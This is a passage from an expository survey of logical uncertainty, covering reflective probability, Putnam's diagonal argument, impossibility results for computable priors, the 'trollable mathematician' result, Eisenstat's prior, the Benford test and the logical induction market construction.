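We also have no obvious reason to expect the method to give probability 1/10 to "the 10^100th digit of π is 7". Inductive coherence can make the probabilities of the ten possible digits add up to 1, but it does not make them equal. Garrabrant and colleagues ask for a method that predicts 1/10 whenever a tenth of the computations in a series print 1 and no fast program can improve on that prediction. They had no reason to think that every inductively coherent method would do this.

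The modified prior arguably fails here. Suppose that a series of computations prints 1 about 30 per cent of the time, in no order that a program can detect, and that 100 results are known. A program that guesses every result at random, with the right frequency, has about 3 chances in 10^27 of matching a typical run of 100. But another program can make no predictions about the first 100 results and start at number 101. The only extra bits it needs are those that specify where to start, and they multiply its prior probability by roughly 1/100², or 1/10,000.

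The silent programs therefore soon outweigh the ones that have made correct predictions. Their predictions about number 101 are no better than predictions made before any result was known, so the prior seems unable to learn the 30 per cent. This argument is a sketch, because it does not fully cover programs that predict some of the results and skip the rest. It also assumes that the results enter as axioms or theorems, which rule out any program that contradicts them. That assumption is natural for computations, since each result is a theorem.

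MIRI's *New papers dividing logical uncertainty into two subproblems* describes the resulting split into two tasks, respecting logical relations between claims and taking account of how often similar claims are true. Researchers had a method for each task, but *Inductive Coherence* leaves open how to combine the two methods.

### An assignment that describes its own probabilities

Hahn's second remedy would add symbols for probabilities to the language. Christiano had already worked on a related problem with Eliezer Yudkowsky, Marcello Herreshoff and Mihály Bárász. In a paper whose draft MIRI announced in *Early draft of naturalistic reflection paper* (2013), they asked whether a coherent assignment P can give probabilities to sentences about P itself.

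Alfred Tarski proved that a language able to express arithmetic cannot define truth for all its own sentences. If it could, it would contain a sentence L equivalent to "L is not true", which is a contradiction. Logicians usually respond by describing truth in a separate, richer language, or by allowing some sentences to be neither true nor false. Christiano and his co-authors used probabilities instead.

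They add a symbol, prob, to the language that is meant to stand for P. P(φ) is the probability of φ, and prob("φ") is the expression for it inside the language. Ideally, for all fractions a and b, P(φ) would lie between a and b exactly when the sentence "prob("φ") lies between a and b" had probability 1.

*Walkthrough of “Definability of Truth in Probabilistic Logic”* explains why no coherent P can meet this demand. Let G be equivalent to the sentence "prob("G") is below 1". If P(G) is below 1, that sentence has probability 1, so P(G) is also 1, which is a contradiction. If P(G) is 1, the equivalent sentence also has probability 1, and the demand then makes P(G) less than 1, which is again a contradiction.

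The paper keeps only one direction, known as the reflection scheme:

if a < P(φ) < b, then P(a < prob("φ") < b) = 1.

A reasoner with such a P knows its own probabilities to within any margin, but it may be unsure of their exact values. *Reflection in Probabilistic Logic*, an online announcement of the result, gives the example "You assign this statement a probability less than 30%." Call it H. Here is what happens if we assume a value for P(H) and apply the scheme:

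| Assumed value of P(H) | What then has probability 1 | What P(H) must be |
|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | prob("H") is below 0.3 | 1 |
| 0.4 | prob("H") is above 0.3 | 0 |
| 0.3 | prob("H") is within any given margin of 0.3 | anything from 0 to 1 |

The only consistent probability for H is 0.3. The reasoner gives probability 0.3 to prob("H") being very slightly below 0.3, and 0.7 to its being 0.3 or very slightly more. These differences are smaller than any ordinary positive fraction, which is possible because models of the axioms can contain extra numbers.

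To show that one P can satisfy the scheme for all sentences together, the proof generalizes this table. For any coherent assignment Q, consider the assignments that describe Q correctly, meaning that they give probability 1 to "prob("φ") lies between a and b" whenever Q(φ) does. The goal is to find a P that describes itself. Shizuo Kakutani's fixed-point theorem guarantees one if the following conditions hold:

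- The coherent assignments that give the axioms probability 1 form a compact, convex set. Convex means that any mixture of two members is also a member.
- At least one assignment describes each Q. One can take any model of the axioms and interpret prob as Q.
- Any mixture of two assignments that describe Q also describes Q.
- Correct description survives limits. If R_n describes Q_n for every n, and R_n and Q_n approach R and Q, then R describes Q.

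The scheme uses intervals because of the last condition. If Q(φ) lies strictly between a and b, then so does Q_n(φ) from some n onwards, and R therefore assigns the required probability of 1. This would fail with exact values, because Q_n(φ) could approach 0.3 without ever reaching it.

The proof shows that such a P exists but gives no way to calculate it. A reasoner with this P is still logically omniscient, so it is uncertain only about sentences the axioms neither prove nor disprove, including some about its own probabilities.

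The reasoner also cannot be certain that its probabilities obey the scheme. G is equivalent to "prob("G") is below 1", and the scheme makes P(G) equal to 1, so the reasoner is certain that prob("G") is below 1. If it were also certain of the scheme, it could infer that "prob("G") is below 1" has probability 1. Since G is equivalent to that sentence, the reasoner would conclude that prob("G") is 1, which contradicts its certainty that prob("G") is below 1.

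*Axioms for typefree subjective probability* (2022) proves a similar limit. It starts from a minimal set of rules under which every theorem has probability 1, and adds the principle that if φ has probability 1, then so does the sentence "φ has probability 1". A sentence much like G makes the combination inconsistent.

The researchers wanted to apply the result to AI systems that build or modify other AI systems. A theorem of Martin Löb implies that a consistent mathematical system cannot prove that everything it proves is true, though it can sometimes prove this about a weaker system. An AI that required such a proof before trusting a successor might therefore have to give each successor weaker axioms than its own. In the announcement, the researchers presented reflective probabilities as a possible way around this obstacle, but said that nobody had yet shown that the approach works.

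A reader of *Reflection in Probabilistic Logic* found a problem with using its probabilities to make decisions. Let K be equivalent to "prob("K") is below 0.1", so that P(K) is 0.1. An agent can take option A, which pays 10 if K is false and nothing if K is true, or option B, which always pays 5. At that probability, A is worth 9 on average. Yet the scheme permits a P in which the agent is certain to take B and K has probability above 1/2 conditional on the agent taking A. Given that conditional probability, A is worth less than 5, so the agent takes B, as it was certain it would. The scheme does not prevent this because it puts no useful limit on probabilities conditional on an action the agent is certain not to take.

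### Relaxing coherence itself

Christiano turned to reasoners with limited computing power in *Non-omniscience, probabilistic inference, and metamathematics*, which MIRI's *New report* (2014) introduces. He proposed an algorithm meant to run in a reasonable time that assigns probabilities to first-order sentences and updates them on observations. He loosened the requirement of logical consistency to make the algorithm fast enough.

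The hard part was loosening the coherence requirement without losing useful inferences or the ability to update correctly. Hacking's rule, for instance, is so loose that a reasoner who makes no inferences can satisfy it.

Christiano also discussed how observations can be evidence about mathematics, treating a mathematical theory as a hidden structure that constrains what people observe. For example, if several independently built calculators all display the same product, a reasoner who has not done the multiplication can become more confident in that answer. A logically omniscient reasoner would already know the product.

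## Can a computable method learn every true generalization?

Demski's prior is not computable, and under it a law never becomes certain just because every instance checked is true. Other priors have the same two defects, and a series of impossibility proofs explains why. The earliest is Hilary Putnam's 1963 argument against Carnap.

### Putnam's contrary sequence

Putnam used a language with one predicate, G, and individuals in a fixed order. Sterkenburg explains in *Putnam's Diagonal Argument and the Impossibility of a Universal Learning Machine* (2018) that Putnam set two conditions for an inductive method. First, if a program could generate the true pattern of G's, the method's probability that the next individual fits the pattern should eventually rise above 1/2 and stay there. Second, the method should be computable, in a fairly weak sense.

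No prior can do both. Suppose P is a computable prior and, for simplicity, that its values are fractions a program can calculate exactly. We can then build a sequence one individual at a time. If P gives the next individual a probability above 1/2 of being G, we make it not G, and otherwise we make it G. A program can generate this sequence because it can calculate P, yet P never gives the actual outcome a probability above 1/2.

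Carnap's m* can miss a pattern as simple as alternation. At the start m* gives G a probability of 1/2, so the first individual in the contrary sequence is G. That raises the probability to 2/3, so the second is not G. The probability then returns to 1/2, so the third is G. The sequence alternates forever, and m* never learns to predict it. We could add some weight for alternation, but the new prior would have its own contrary sequence.

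Carnap replied that his published measures assumed no order among individuals. Once order mattered, he would consider only "laws of finite span", in which each outcome depends on a fixed number of outcomes just before it. These include alternation but not Putnam's own example, that the individuals in prime-numbered places are red. Carnap said that no physicist would take that example seriously.

His restriction does avoid the argument. A program can list all exact laws of finite span, so a computable prior can give each of them some weight and learn whichever is true. But Putnam had already argued, when he introduced his example, that scientists could discover the prime-number law if it held, so an adequate method should be able to discover it too. Whether or not he was right about physics, he seems right about mathematics, where patterns often depend on a number's exact position.

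Putnam also blamed priors in particular. A scientist can instead use the first hypothesis anyone has proposed that fits all the data so far, and will then settle on the true hypothesis if somebody ever proposes it. Sterkenburg finds this comparison unfair because it leaves open where the hypotheses come from. If a program proposes them, the same trick produces a computable pattern that is not on its list. And if we had a list of every pattern, we could build a prior by giving each entry some weight.

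Solomonoff's universal semimeasure learns every computable pattern, so it can't be computable. A program can approximate its values from below, but predicting the next bit requires dividing one value by another, and estimates of that ratio can move up or down. Sterkenburg argues that this brings Putnam's problem back. Putnam's construction, when applied to a predictor that is only computably approximable, produces a sequence that is also computably approximable but that the predictor fails to learn. So no computably approximable method can learn everything that other such methods can.

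### From sequences to arithmetic

A similar trick shows that no coherent prior that is certain of the axioms of Peano arithmetic can be computable. Suppose that P is such a prior. Write a program d that calculates, to within 0.1, the probability that P gives to the sentence "d prints 1". If the result is above 0.5, d prints 0, and otherwise it prints 1. (A standard technique lets a program refer to its own text.)

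The axioms can prove the result of any finite computation, so if d prints 0, they prove that it does. P("d prints 1") must then be 0, but d prints 0 only if this probability is at least 0.4. If d prints 1, the probability must be 1, but d prints 1 only if it is at most 0.6. Both cases are impossible, so P can't be computable.

This leaves priors that are computably approximable, such as Demski's. *At the Edge of Putnam's Program* (Mercier, Lopez-Wild and Spiegel, 2026) proves in two steps that the Gaifman condition rules these out as well. The first step applies the argument used for Goldbach's conjecture one quantifier at a time. The argument works for "there exists" as well as "for all". If "there exists an x such that F(x)" is true, some instance has probability 1, so the finite "or" sentences reach probability 1. If it is false, they all have probability 0. A coherent P that is certain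 of the axioms and satisfies the Gaifman condition therefore gives every true sentence of arithmetic probability 1 and every false one probability 0.

The second step uses Tarski's theorem that arithmetic cannot define its own truth. If a program printed estimates that converged to P, the condition "from some stage on, every estimate for φ is above 1/2" would hold for exactly the true sentences. Arithmetic can express this condition because it can describe what programs print, so it would define its own truth. The theorem rules this out, so no such program exists.

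The same argument rules out any P that a formula of arithmetic can define, however many quantifiers the formula has. So even a machine that could look up whether any given program stops couldn't calculate P.

Mercier and colleagues point out that the Gaifman condition follows from coherence if every possible world contains only individuals that have names. Gaifman and Snir's worlds meet this requirement, since they all share the ordinary natural numbers. Gaifman and Snir knew that no formula could define their probabilities. They called a prior definable if a formula defines its values for quantifier-free empirical sentences, such as "toss 13 lands heads", because these values determine all its other values.

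Mercier and colleagues reply that this defeats the purpose of having arithmetic in the language, because the definable part of the prior no longer covers arithmetic. They are right if the aim is a usable prior. Gaifman and Snir's definition still works for classifying random sequences, which was their main purpose.

Without the Gaifman condition, computably approximable priors are easy to find. One can be built by going through all the sentences in order and accepting each one unless the axioms and the sentences accepted so far refute it. The accepted sentences form a complete theory, and the prior gives them probability 1 and all other sentences probability 0. A program can approximate this prior by searching longer and longer for refutations. Such a prior can't learn from observations because its probabilities are all 0 or 1 already, but a mixture of several, each with different assumptions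 about empirical facts, can.

Mercier and colleagues think this is inadequate, because at no finite stage can anyone tell how close the estimates are. Statisticians also rely on results about infinitely large samples, but they usually know how fast their methods converge. "For finite beings like us," they write, "a miss here is as good as a mile." The complaint is fair when we know only how a prior behaves in the limit, but it has less force against methods whose estimates must meet standards before the limit, as inductive coherence requires.

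### Believing every law that one can check

The Gaifman condition applies to every quantified sentence. A weaker property, Gaifman inductivity, requires only that belief in a true Π1 sentence, such as Goldbach's conjecture if it is true, tend to 1 as the reasoner checks all its instances. This seems like a minimal requirement for a method that learns from examples.

At a workshop in July 2013, Will Sawin and Abram Demski proved that if a computable method has some plausible coherence properties and its probabilities for true Π1 sentences converge to 1, then it gives arbitrarily low limiting probabilities to some short, true Π2 sentences. MIRI released their report in 2014.

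A short argument shows how this comes about. It needs three assumptions:

- For every sentence φ, a program prints an endless series of estimates of its probability.
- If φ is a true Π1 sentence, its estimates tend to 1.
- If the axioms of arithmetic prove that φ and ψ are not both true, and the estimates for φ tend to 1, then the estimates for ψ tend to 0.

A method of this kind eventually rejects every false Π2 sentence. Suppose the twin prime conjecture is false. Then for some number N, the Π1 sentence "there are no twin primes above N" is true, and the estimates for it tend to 1. Because this sentence contradicts the twin prime conjecture, the estimates for the conjecture tend to 0.

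Now let S be equivalent to the sentence "for every k and m, some estimate for S after stage m is below 1/k". This is a Π2 sentence, since a program can check any particular estimate. If S were false, its estimates would tend to 0, as they do for any false Π2 sentence, and that would make S true. So S is true, and its estimates fall below each 1/k infinitely often. If they have a limit, it is 0.

S is an artificial sentence about the method's own estimates, so the argument doesn't show that the method would reject the twin prime conjecture if it were true. Making an exception for S wouldn't help, because the same argument would apply to the revised method with a new sentence about that method's estimates.

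The estimates in this argument don't have to converge for every sentence. If we also require them to converge to a coherent P that is certain of the axioms, the requirements contradict each other. A sentence's settling stage is the first stage from which its estimates never differ from each other by more than 0.1. Let R be a sentence equivalent to "the estimate for R at its settling stage is below 0.5".

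Suppose the settling stage is number 1,000. A true Π1 sentence can state this by listing the changes that rule out each earlier stage and adding that no two estimates from stage 1,000 on differ by more than 0.1. P is certain of this sentence, and the estimate at stage 1,000 can be computed, so P must give R probability 1 if R is true and 0 if R is false. But if R is true, its estimates stay below 0.6 from that stage on, so they can't converge to 1. If R is false, they stay at 0.4 or above, so they can't converge to 0.

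A coherent, computably approximable reasoner that is certain of the axioms must therefore doubt some true Π1 sentences forever, however many instances it checks. Demski's prior is one example.

### Misleading a mathematician with true theorems

One response is to keep the prior computable and let the reasoner learn logic from proofs. The prior then has to obey only the laws of propositional logic, which deal with "and", "or" and "not" and can be checked with truth tables. When somebody proves a theorem, the reasoner conditions on it.

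Demski's *All Mathematicians are Trollable* shows that someone who chooses which theorems to prove can push such a reasoner's beliefs up and down at will. The proof for this case, mainly by Scott Garrabrant, assumes that the prior gives every theorem a positive probability.

Let φ be a sentence that the reasoner is unsure about. As with the program d above, the troll can find a theorem T whose probability given φ is, according to the reasoner, about 1/2 or less. Since T is a theorem, so is "φ implies T", and the troll shows the reasoner a proof of only this weaker statement.

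Suppose that φ has probability 1/2 and that T has probability 1/2 given φ. The reasoner then gives 1/4 to "φ and T", 1/4 to "φ and not T", and 1/2 to "not φ". Learning that φ implies T eliminates the second case, so the probability of φ falls to (1/4)/(3/4) = 1/3, which halves the odds on φ. The troll then finds a new T for the reasoner's new beliefs and repeats the process. The probability falls to 1/5, then 1/9, and after ten rounds it is 1/1025.

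The troll raises the probability of φ again by proving statements of the form "not φ implies T". If the axioms neither prove nor disprove φ, the troll can keep lowering and raising the probability forever, even though every statement it proves is true.

Each step resembles something that mathematicians do. Demski's example is the Banach–Tarski paradox. The axiom of choice implies that a ball can be divided into finitely many pieces and reassembled into two balls of the original size, and someone who learns this may reasonably become less confident in the axiom. The problem is that every sentence, like its negation, has infinitely many consequences that the reasoner doesn't yet expect.

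Demski worries less about malicious trolls than about reasoners that mislead themselves through the order in which they search for proofs. The troll can also manipulate belief in a sentence that somebody will later prove or refute, so the harm isn't limited to undecidable sentences. A reader suggested that a prover alternating between implications for φ and for "not φ" would keep the probability within a range, but this depends on the prover.

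He had also hoped it would help if the reasoner conditioned on "somebody can prove φ implies T" rather than on "φ implies T" itself. But he proved that a troll can manipulate this reasoner too, under slightly different conditions.

In *No Good Logical Conditional Probability* (2015), Garrabrant had already used the halving step to prove a result that does not assume computability. He considers functions that give the probability of any sentence given any consistent theory. He starts with a sentence s that logic does not settle. He then repeatedly picks a sentence r that is not yet settled given s, and adds to the theory whichever of "s implies r" and "s implies not r" at least halves the odds on s. If s starts with any probability below 1, its odds must fall to 0 once the theory contains infinitely many of these implications, although the theory does not refute s. So no such function that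 is coherent by his definition gives probability 1 only to what the theory proves. The mathematician János Kramár replied that a good method need not be able to condition on every infinite set of sentences, since no program could list some of these sets.

### Eisenstat's prior

Someone at MIRI suggested that the trolled reasoner goes wrong by ignoring where its information comes from. If a friend shows you ten red balls from a pit, your conclusion about the pit should depend on whether the friend picked them at random. Demski's *An Untrollable Mathematician* describes a simple prior, found by Sam Eisenstat, that takes the source into account.

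Like Demski's prior of 2012, the prior builds a list from sentences drawn at random, but it rejects a sentence only if a truth table shows that it contradicts the list. The truth table treats "for all x, F(x)" as a single unit. This check always finishes, so a program can calculate the probabilities to any accuracy.

The new idea is to read the list as the order in which someone will announce theorems. If the seventh announcement is "φ implies T", the reasoner conditions on the fact that this sentence is seventh on the list, which is more specific than the fact that φ implies T. The reasoner's new probabilities come from continuing the random process from the seven sentences announced so far.

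Suppose each draw produces φ with probability 0.1 and "not φ" with probability 0.1. As long as the announcements have not settled φ, the next draw could produce either sentence, so the probability of φ stays between 0.1 and 0.9 whatever the troll announces. The ordinary Bayesian's probability for φ fell to 1/1025 after ten announcements.

For a long sentence, which might come up once in a billion draws, these bounds still let a troll move the probability a long way. More importantly, the probabilities provably converge. If the announcements eventually settle φ, its probability ends at 1 or 0. If they never do, there is a finite set of sentences, including φ and "not φ", so large that the process will almost certainly draw one of these two before it draws anything outside the set. There are only finitely many ways to assign truth values to the sentences in the set, so after some stage the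 announcements have ruled out every combination they will ever rule out. From then on, announcements can hardly change the probability of φ.

The limit depends only on which sentences somebody eventually announces, so a troll can delay convergence by reordering them but can't change the limit. If the sentences include every theorem of Peano arithmetic, the limit is coherent and assigns probability 1 to the axioms.

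Eisenstat's prior is not Gaifman inductive. If Goldbach's conjecture is true but has no proof, the process always has some chance of drawing the conjecture's negation next, so the conjecture's probability stays below 1 by at least a fixed amount. Unlike the modified version of Demski's prior, Eisenstat's prior also cannot learn that a program's claims are reliable before those claims are proved.

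*Further Progress on a Bayesian Version of Logical Uncertainty* (Appel 2018) sketches a version that would learn this. It draws programs that accept or reject lists of sentences within a time limit, and it drops any program that rejects the announcements made so far. One such program might reject every list that contradicts a calculator whose answers have always been right. Appel did not prove that the method works. One problem Appel found is that a program may reject both φ and "not φ", and the process then has to drop it. The reasoner may therefore expect even a correct constraint to fail eventually.

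### What can we ask of a computable reasoner?

Some philosophers now treat computability as part of the theory of rational belief. Lopez-Wild, in *Computable Bayesian Epistemology*, argues that people cannot have a duty to do what no program could do, even with unlimited time and memory. He uses this principle to defend countable additivity.

He proved that, on the spaces statisticians normally use, every computable probability measure is countably additive. De Finetti's lottery, in which every natural number has the same chance, shows why. The even-numbered tickets together should have a chance of 1/2. A program that estimates the chance for a set of tickets must print its estimate after checking finitely many of them, say the first thousand. It would therefore print the same estimate for the even numbers up to a thousand, which should have a chance of 0.

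In arithmetic, no program can satisfy the Gaifman condition, the counterpart of countable additivity for quantified sentences, so Lopez-Wild's principle implies that nobody has a duty to satisfy it. This impossibility is compatible with his result about a program that learns, because that program learns about a set one piece at a time, whereas a quantified sentence refers to all numbers at once. The principle also implies that nobody has a duty to be both coherent and certain of the axioms of arithmetic, since no computable prior is both.

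Other work identifies when a computable prior learns successfully. *Algorithmic Randomness, Effective Disintegrations, and Rates of Convergence to the Truth* (2024) proves that a computable prior is guaranteed to converge to the truth on exactly those sequences of observations that are random with respect to that prior, meaning that they pass every randomness test in a certain computable class. Huttegger, Walsh and Zaffora Blando (2025) draw on this theorem in *Bayesian Convergence for Computably Bounded Agents*. *Algorithmic randomness and the weak merging of computable probability measures* (2025) uses similar notions of randomness to describe when the predictions of different computable priors converge to one another.

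Putnam's contrary sequence is not random relative to the prior it defeats. That prior gives the sequence's first n terms a probability of at most 1/2^n, so a Bayesian who holds it can be certain in advance that the sequence will not occur. Huttegger and his co-authors use their results to answer sceptics who think that convergence theorems have little philosophical value. Their answer is less reassuring in mathematics, because the truths of arithmetic are not drawn at random from the reasoner's prior.

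In this table, "certain of arithmetic" means that the prior gives the axioms of Peano arithmetic probability 1.

| Required properties | Can one method have them all? | Reason or example |
|---|---|---|
| Computable; learns every computable sequence | No | Putnam's contrary sequence |
| Computably approximable; learns every computable sequence | Yes | Universal semimeasure |
| Coherent; certain of arithmetic; computable | No | The program d |
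| Coherent; certain of arithmetic; computably approximable | Yes | Demski's prior, starting from the axioms |
| Coherent; certain of arithmetic; computably approximable; Gaifman condition | No | It would define truth |
| Coherent; certain of arithmetic; computably approximable; Gaifman inductivity | No | The sentence R |
| Computable estimates; Gaifman inductivity; rejects whatever contradicts a sentence whose estimates tend to 1 | Yes, but estimates for some true Π2 sentences keep returning close to 0 | The sentence S |
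| Computable; conditions on theorems; converges whatever their order | No | The troll's implications |
| Computable; conditions on the order of announcements; converges whatever that order | Yes | Eisenstat's prior |

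## How does logical induction assign probabilities?

Most of the results so far concern the probabilities that a method approaches after unlimited computation. We can't use them to decide what to believe about a remote digit of π before anyone has computed it. In 2015 and 2016, Scott Garrabrant and others at MIRI therefore stopped looking for one ideal prior to approximate and asked how a sequence of beliefs should improve as computing time grows. In particular, they asked how good the probability of the nth sentence in a series should be when the reasoner has had only a short time, depending on n, to consider it.

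### The Benford test

*Asymptotic Logical Uncertainty and the Benford Test* (Garrabrant, Benson-Tilsen and colleagues, 2016) uses first digits as its example. Under Benford's law, the fraction of numbers in a collection that start with the digit d is log10(1 + 1/d), which is about 30 per cent for 1 and under 5 per cent for 9. The powers of 3 provably follow this law.

The Benford test uses a sequence of powers of 3 that grows extremely fast. It starts with 3^3 = 27 and 3^27 = 7,625,597,484,987. The next number is a tower of exponents, 3^(3^(3^…)), with 7,625,597,484,987 threes in it, and probably nobody will ever know its first digit. The reasonable probability that this digit is a 1 seems to be log10(2), or about 0.301. A program passes the test if its probabilities for "the nth number begins with a 1" approach log10(2) as n grows, and if it stays within a time limit presumably too short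 to calculate the numbers.

A programmer could pass the test by writing 0.301 into the program, so passing is interesting only if the program finds the figure itself. The program also has to check that no quick calculation does better. If every third number in the series reliably began with a 1, 0.301 would be a poor answer for those numbers, even if it matched the overall frequency.

Garrabrant and colleagues therefore define an irreducible pattern with probability p. This is a series of sentences, each provable or refutable, in which every quick program that picks out some of the sentences finds that about the same fraction, p, are true. If the program is K bits long, the fraction among the first m sentences it picks must differ from p by less than

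c × K × √(log log m) / √m,

where c is a constant. Tosses of a biased coin would keep within such a margin with probability 1, and no margin that shrinks faster as m grows would have this property.

To find a probability for sentence number N, their algorithm tests the values 0, 1/N, 2/N and so on up to 1. It scores each value P through a game between two short programs, Y and X. Y picks out a class of sentences containing the target, and X then picks out a reference class that also contains it. The algorithm takes the sentences in both classes that it has already decided and measures how far the fraction of true ones is from P, relative to the margin above. The score is this discrepancy or the length of X, whichever is larger. Y is chosen to make the score high and X to make it low, and the algorithm selects the P with the lowest final score.

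Suppose the target belongs to an irreducible pattern with probability p, and let Z be the program that picks out this pattern. If P is close to p, setting X to Z keeps the score below a fixed bound for every N, because no Y can then produce a large discrepancy. If P is not close to p, Y can be set to Z. Any X short enough to keep the score below the bound then shares more and more decided sentences with the pattern as N grows, and the fraction of these sentences that are true tends to p. This evidence against P eventually pushes the score above the bound, so the chosen P must approach p.

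The proof covers every irreducible pattern, but nobody has proved that the Benford series is one. Garrabrant and colleagues assume that its first digits follow Benford's law and that no quick program can predict them. Their algorithm is also not designed to be coherent, even in the limit. It learns frequencies but not logical relations, the reverse of what inductive coherence guarantees.

### A market in sentences

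In *Logical Induction*, Garrabrant, Benson-Tilsen, Critch, Soares and Taylor (2016) derived both kinds of learning from a single condition about betting. They limit the bookie's computing time, whereas Hacking limited the bookie's knowledge.

The theory divides time into days. A program called the deductive process prints theorems, and by day n it has printed a finite list, D_n. It never removes a theorem from the list. For example, D_n could contain every theorem of Peano arithmetic with a proof of at most n characters.

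Each day the reasoner announces a price between 0 and 1 for every sentence. A share in φ is worth 1 if φ is true and 0 if it is false, and the reasoner must buy or sell shares at the announced price. The price of φ on day n is the probability the reasoner assigns to φ on that day.

A trader is a program that writes an order each day. An efficient trader finishes the order for day n in time that grows no faster than some fixed power of n. For each sentence, the order gives the number of shares to buy or sell as a formula that can use that day's prices and all earlier ones. The formulas use only continuous operations, so a tiny change in price can't turn a large purchase into a large sale. A trader can't buy one share below 0.50 and sell one otherwise, but it can gradually reduce its purchases as the price approaches 0.50 and then gradually begin to sell.

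The scheme works only if traders' orders vary continuously with prices. Let χ be a sentence equivalent to "the price of χ today is below 0.50". At any price below 0.50, χ is true and a share is worth 1. At 0.50 or above, χ is false and a share is worth nothing. A trader that bought below 0.50 and sold at 0.50 or above would therefore profit at every price. A trader that shifts continuously from buying to selling does neither at some price in between, and so makes no profit there.

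A trader may own shares in sentences that are not yet settled. Garrabrant and colleagues value these shares on day n separately in each world that is still plausible. A world assigns "true" or "false" to every sentence in a way that obeys the truth tables for "and", "or" and "not", and it is plausible on day n if it makes everything in D_n true. As in Eisenstat's prior, the truth tables treat a quantified sentence as a single unit, so a world can stay plausible for a long time before the deductive process outputs a theorem that rules it out.

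A trader exploits the market if its net worth, across all days and all the worlds plausible on each day, has a lower bound but no upper bound. The logical induction criterion requires that no efficient trader exploits the market. A logical inductor is a computable sequence of prices that meets this criterion.

Suppose that a share of "1 + 1 = 2" costs 0.50 every day, that the deductive process prints the sentence on day 20, and that a trader buys one share a day. By day 19 the trader has spent 9.50, and its net worth is −9.50 in the plausible worlds where the sentence is false. From day 20 those worlds are no longer plausible, and the trader's net worth is 10 and grows by 0.50 every day. The trader exploits the market because its net worth grows without limit and never falls below −9.50. If the trader instead bought shares of a sentence that the axioms neither prove nor refute, at the same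 price, its net worth after n days would be n/2 in some plausible worlds and −n/2 in others. It would not exploit the market, because its net worth would have no lower limit.

Some traders can profit even if the sentences they trade are never proved or disproved. Suppose shares of φ and "not φ" each cost 0.40. A trader that buys one of each pays 0.80. In every plausible world, exactly one of the two sentences is true, so the pair is worth 1 and the trader gains 0.20. If it does this every day at the same prices, its net worth grows without limit and it takes no risk.

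Suppose the trader's orders vary smoothly with the prices. If s is the sum of the two prices, the trader buys 1 − s shares of each sentence when s is below 1 and sells s − 1 shares of each when s is above 1. It then gains (1 − s)² that day in every plausible world, which is 0.04 when s is 0.80. Against a logical inductor, the total of these daily gains must be finite, so s must tend to 1.

### How the algorithm finds its prices

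For any deductive process, Garrabrant and colleagues construct a program whose prices meet the criterion. They begin with a single trader. The program can read this trader's order formula before it sets the prices.

Suppose this trader deals only in φ. It buys one share at prices of 0.60 or less and sells one share at prices of 0.80 or more. In between, it buys 10 × (0.70 − p) shares at price p, where a negative number means selling. The program works with an artificial adjustment that adds the number of shares bought to the price, again counting sales as negative, and limits the result to between 0 and 1.

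| Price of φ | Trader's order | Price after adjustment |
|---|---|---|
| 0.50 | buy 1 | 1 |
| 0.65 | buy 0.5 | 1 |
| 0.70 | none | 0.70 |
| 0.75 | sell 0.5 | 0.25 |
| 0.90 | sell 1 | 0 |

The adjustment leaves only the price 0.70 unchanged. At that price the trader doesn't trade, so it cannot gain anything.

With more than one sentence, the program has to find all the prices together, because an order for one sentence can depend on the price of another. For m sentences, the possible price lists form an m-dimensional cube. The adjustment is continuous and keeps every list inside the cube, so by Brouwer's fixed-point theorem it leaves at least one list unchanged. At such a list, the trader buys a sentence only if its price is 1 and sells one only if its price is 0, so neither trade makes a profit in any world.

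The exact fixed prices may not be fractions, so the program uses prices at which the trader gains at most 1/2^n on day n in any world. In the example, at a price of 0.71 the trader sells 0.1 shares and gains 0.071 if φ is false. This is acceptable on day 3, when the allowance is 0.125, but not on day 4, when it is 0.0625. The allowances for all days add up to 1, so the trader's total gain cannot exceed 1. The program finds suitable prices by going through all possible lists of fractions until one works.

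This defeats one trader, but the criterion requires defeating every efficient trader, so the program combines them all into one. It first gives each trader a budget, because if it simply added up their orders, the enormous losses of a bad trader could hide the gains of a good one. If a trader has only 0.25 of its budget left in some plausible world, and today's order could lose 0.50 in that world, the program halves the order. If the trader's losses have ever reached the whole budget in a plausible world, the program ignores all its later orders. A trader that exploits the market has limited losses, so some budget is large enough never to affect it.

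No program can tell in general which other programs are efficient, but a program can pair every trader with every time limit of the right form and cancel the trader's order whenever it exceeds the limit. The resulting list includes every efficient trader. From day k onwards, the combined trader includes one copy of trader number k for each whole-number budget b, and multiplies that copy's orders by 1/2^(k+b).

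These scaled-down budgets add up to 2, so the combined trader can never lose more than 2. If any efficient trader exploited the market, its scaled-down gains would still have no upper limit. The others could lose at most 2 between them, so the combined trader would exploit the market too. But the program sets its prices so that the combined trader never gains more than 1, so no efficient trader can exploit the market.

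For example, two traders might trade shares in φ. Trader A buys 0.9 − p shares at price p and has weight 1/2. Trader B buys 0.3 − p shares and has weight 1/4. Their weighted orders cancel at p = 0.70, where A buys 0.1 shares and B sells 0.1. If φ is true, A gains 0.03 and B loses 0.03. If B keeps losing on similar sentences, it runs out of money, and the price moves to 0.90. Prices thus come to reflect the traders whose bets have succeeded.

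With infinitely many traders, it is much harder to explain why a particular price moved. In *A Formal Approach to the Problem of Logical Non-Omniscience*, Garrabrant, Benson-Tilsen and colleagues (2017) concede that their algorithm does not update its probabilities in a very transparent way, and they leave open whether the individual steps have a more principled explanation.

### Learning ahead of proof

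Suppose a program can quickly print a sequence of theorems, φ_1, φ_2, φ_3, ..., though their proofs may be extremely long. In a logical inductor, the price of φ_n on day n tends to 1. The proof of this result shows how a trader would profit if the price did not tend to 1.

If the price does not tend to 1, then for some number below 1, say 0.80, φ_n costs that much or less on day n for infinitely many n. Consider a trader that looks only at φ_n on day n. It aims to buy a full share at 0.80 or less, nothing at 0.90 or more, and a proportionate amount in between. It reduces its orders when necessary so that it never holds more than one share in total of sentences it hasn't yet seen proved. Once it sees that the deductive process has printed a sentence, its shares in that sentence stop counting towards the limit.

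The trader holds at most one unproved share at a time, bought for less than 0.90. Even in the worst plausible world, where that share is worthless, the trader's net worth never falls below −0.90. Every sentence in the series is a theorem, so the deductive process eventually prints each one the trader has bought, and the trader can then buy again. Because low prices keep coming back, the trader buys an unlimited number of shares and gains at least 0.10 on each. It therefore exploits the market, which is impossible if the market is a logical inductor.

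The trader is also efficient. It can print the sentences quickly and check for proofs by running the deductive process for a limited time each day. It may find a proof late, but this only delays its next purchase.

For example, suppose a very slow program always prints 0, 1 or 2, but the axioms don't prove this in general. Each statement "on input n, the program prints 0, 1 or 2" is still a theorem, because running the program proves it. The statements are easy to write down, so for large n their prices on day n are close to 1, even if the program needs 2^n days for input n. Garrabrant and colleagues compare this to the mathematician G. H. Hardy, who could come to trust Srinivasa Ramanujan's unproved formulas after checking enough of them.

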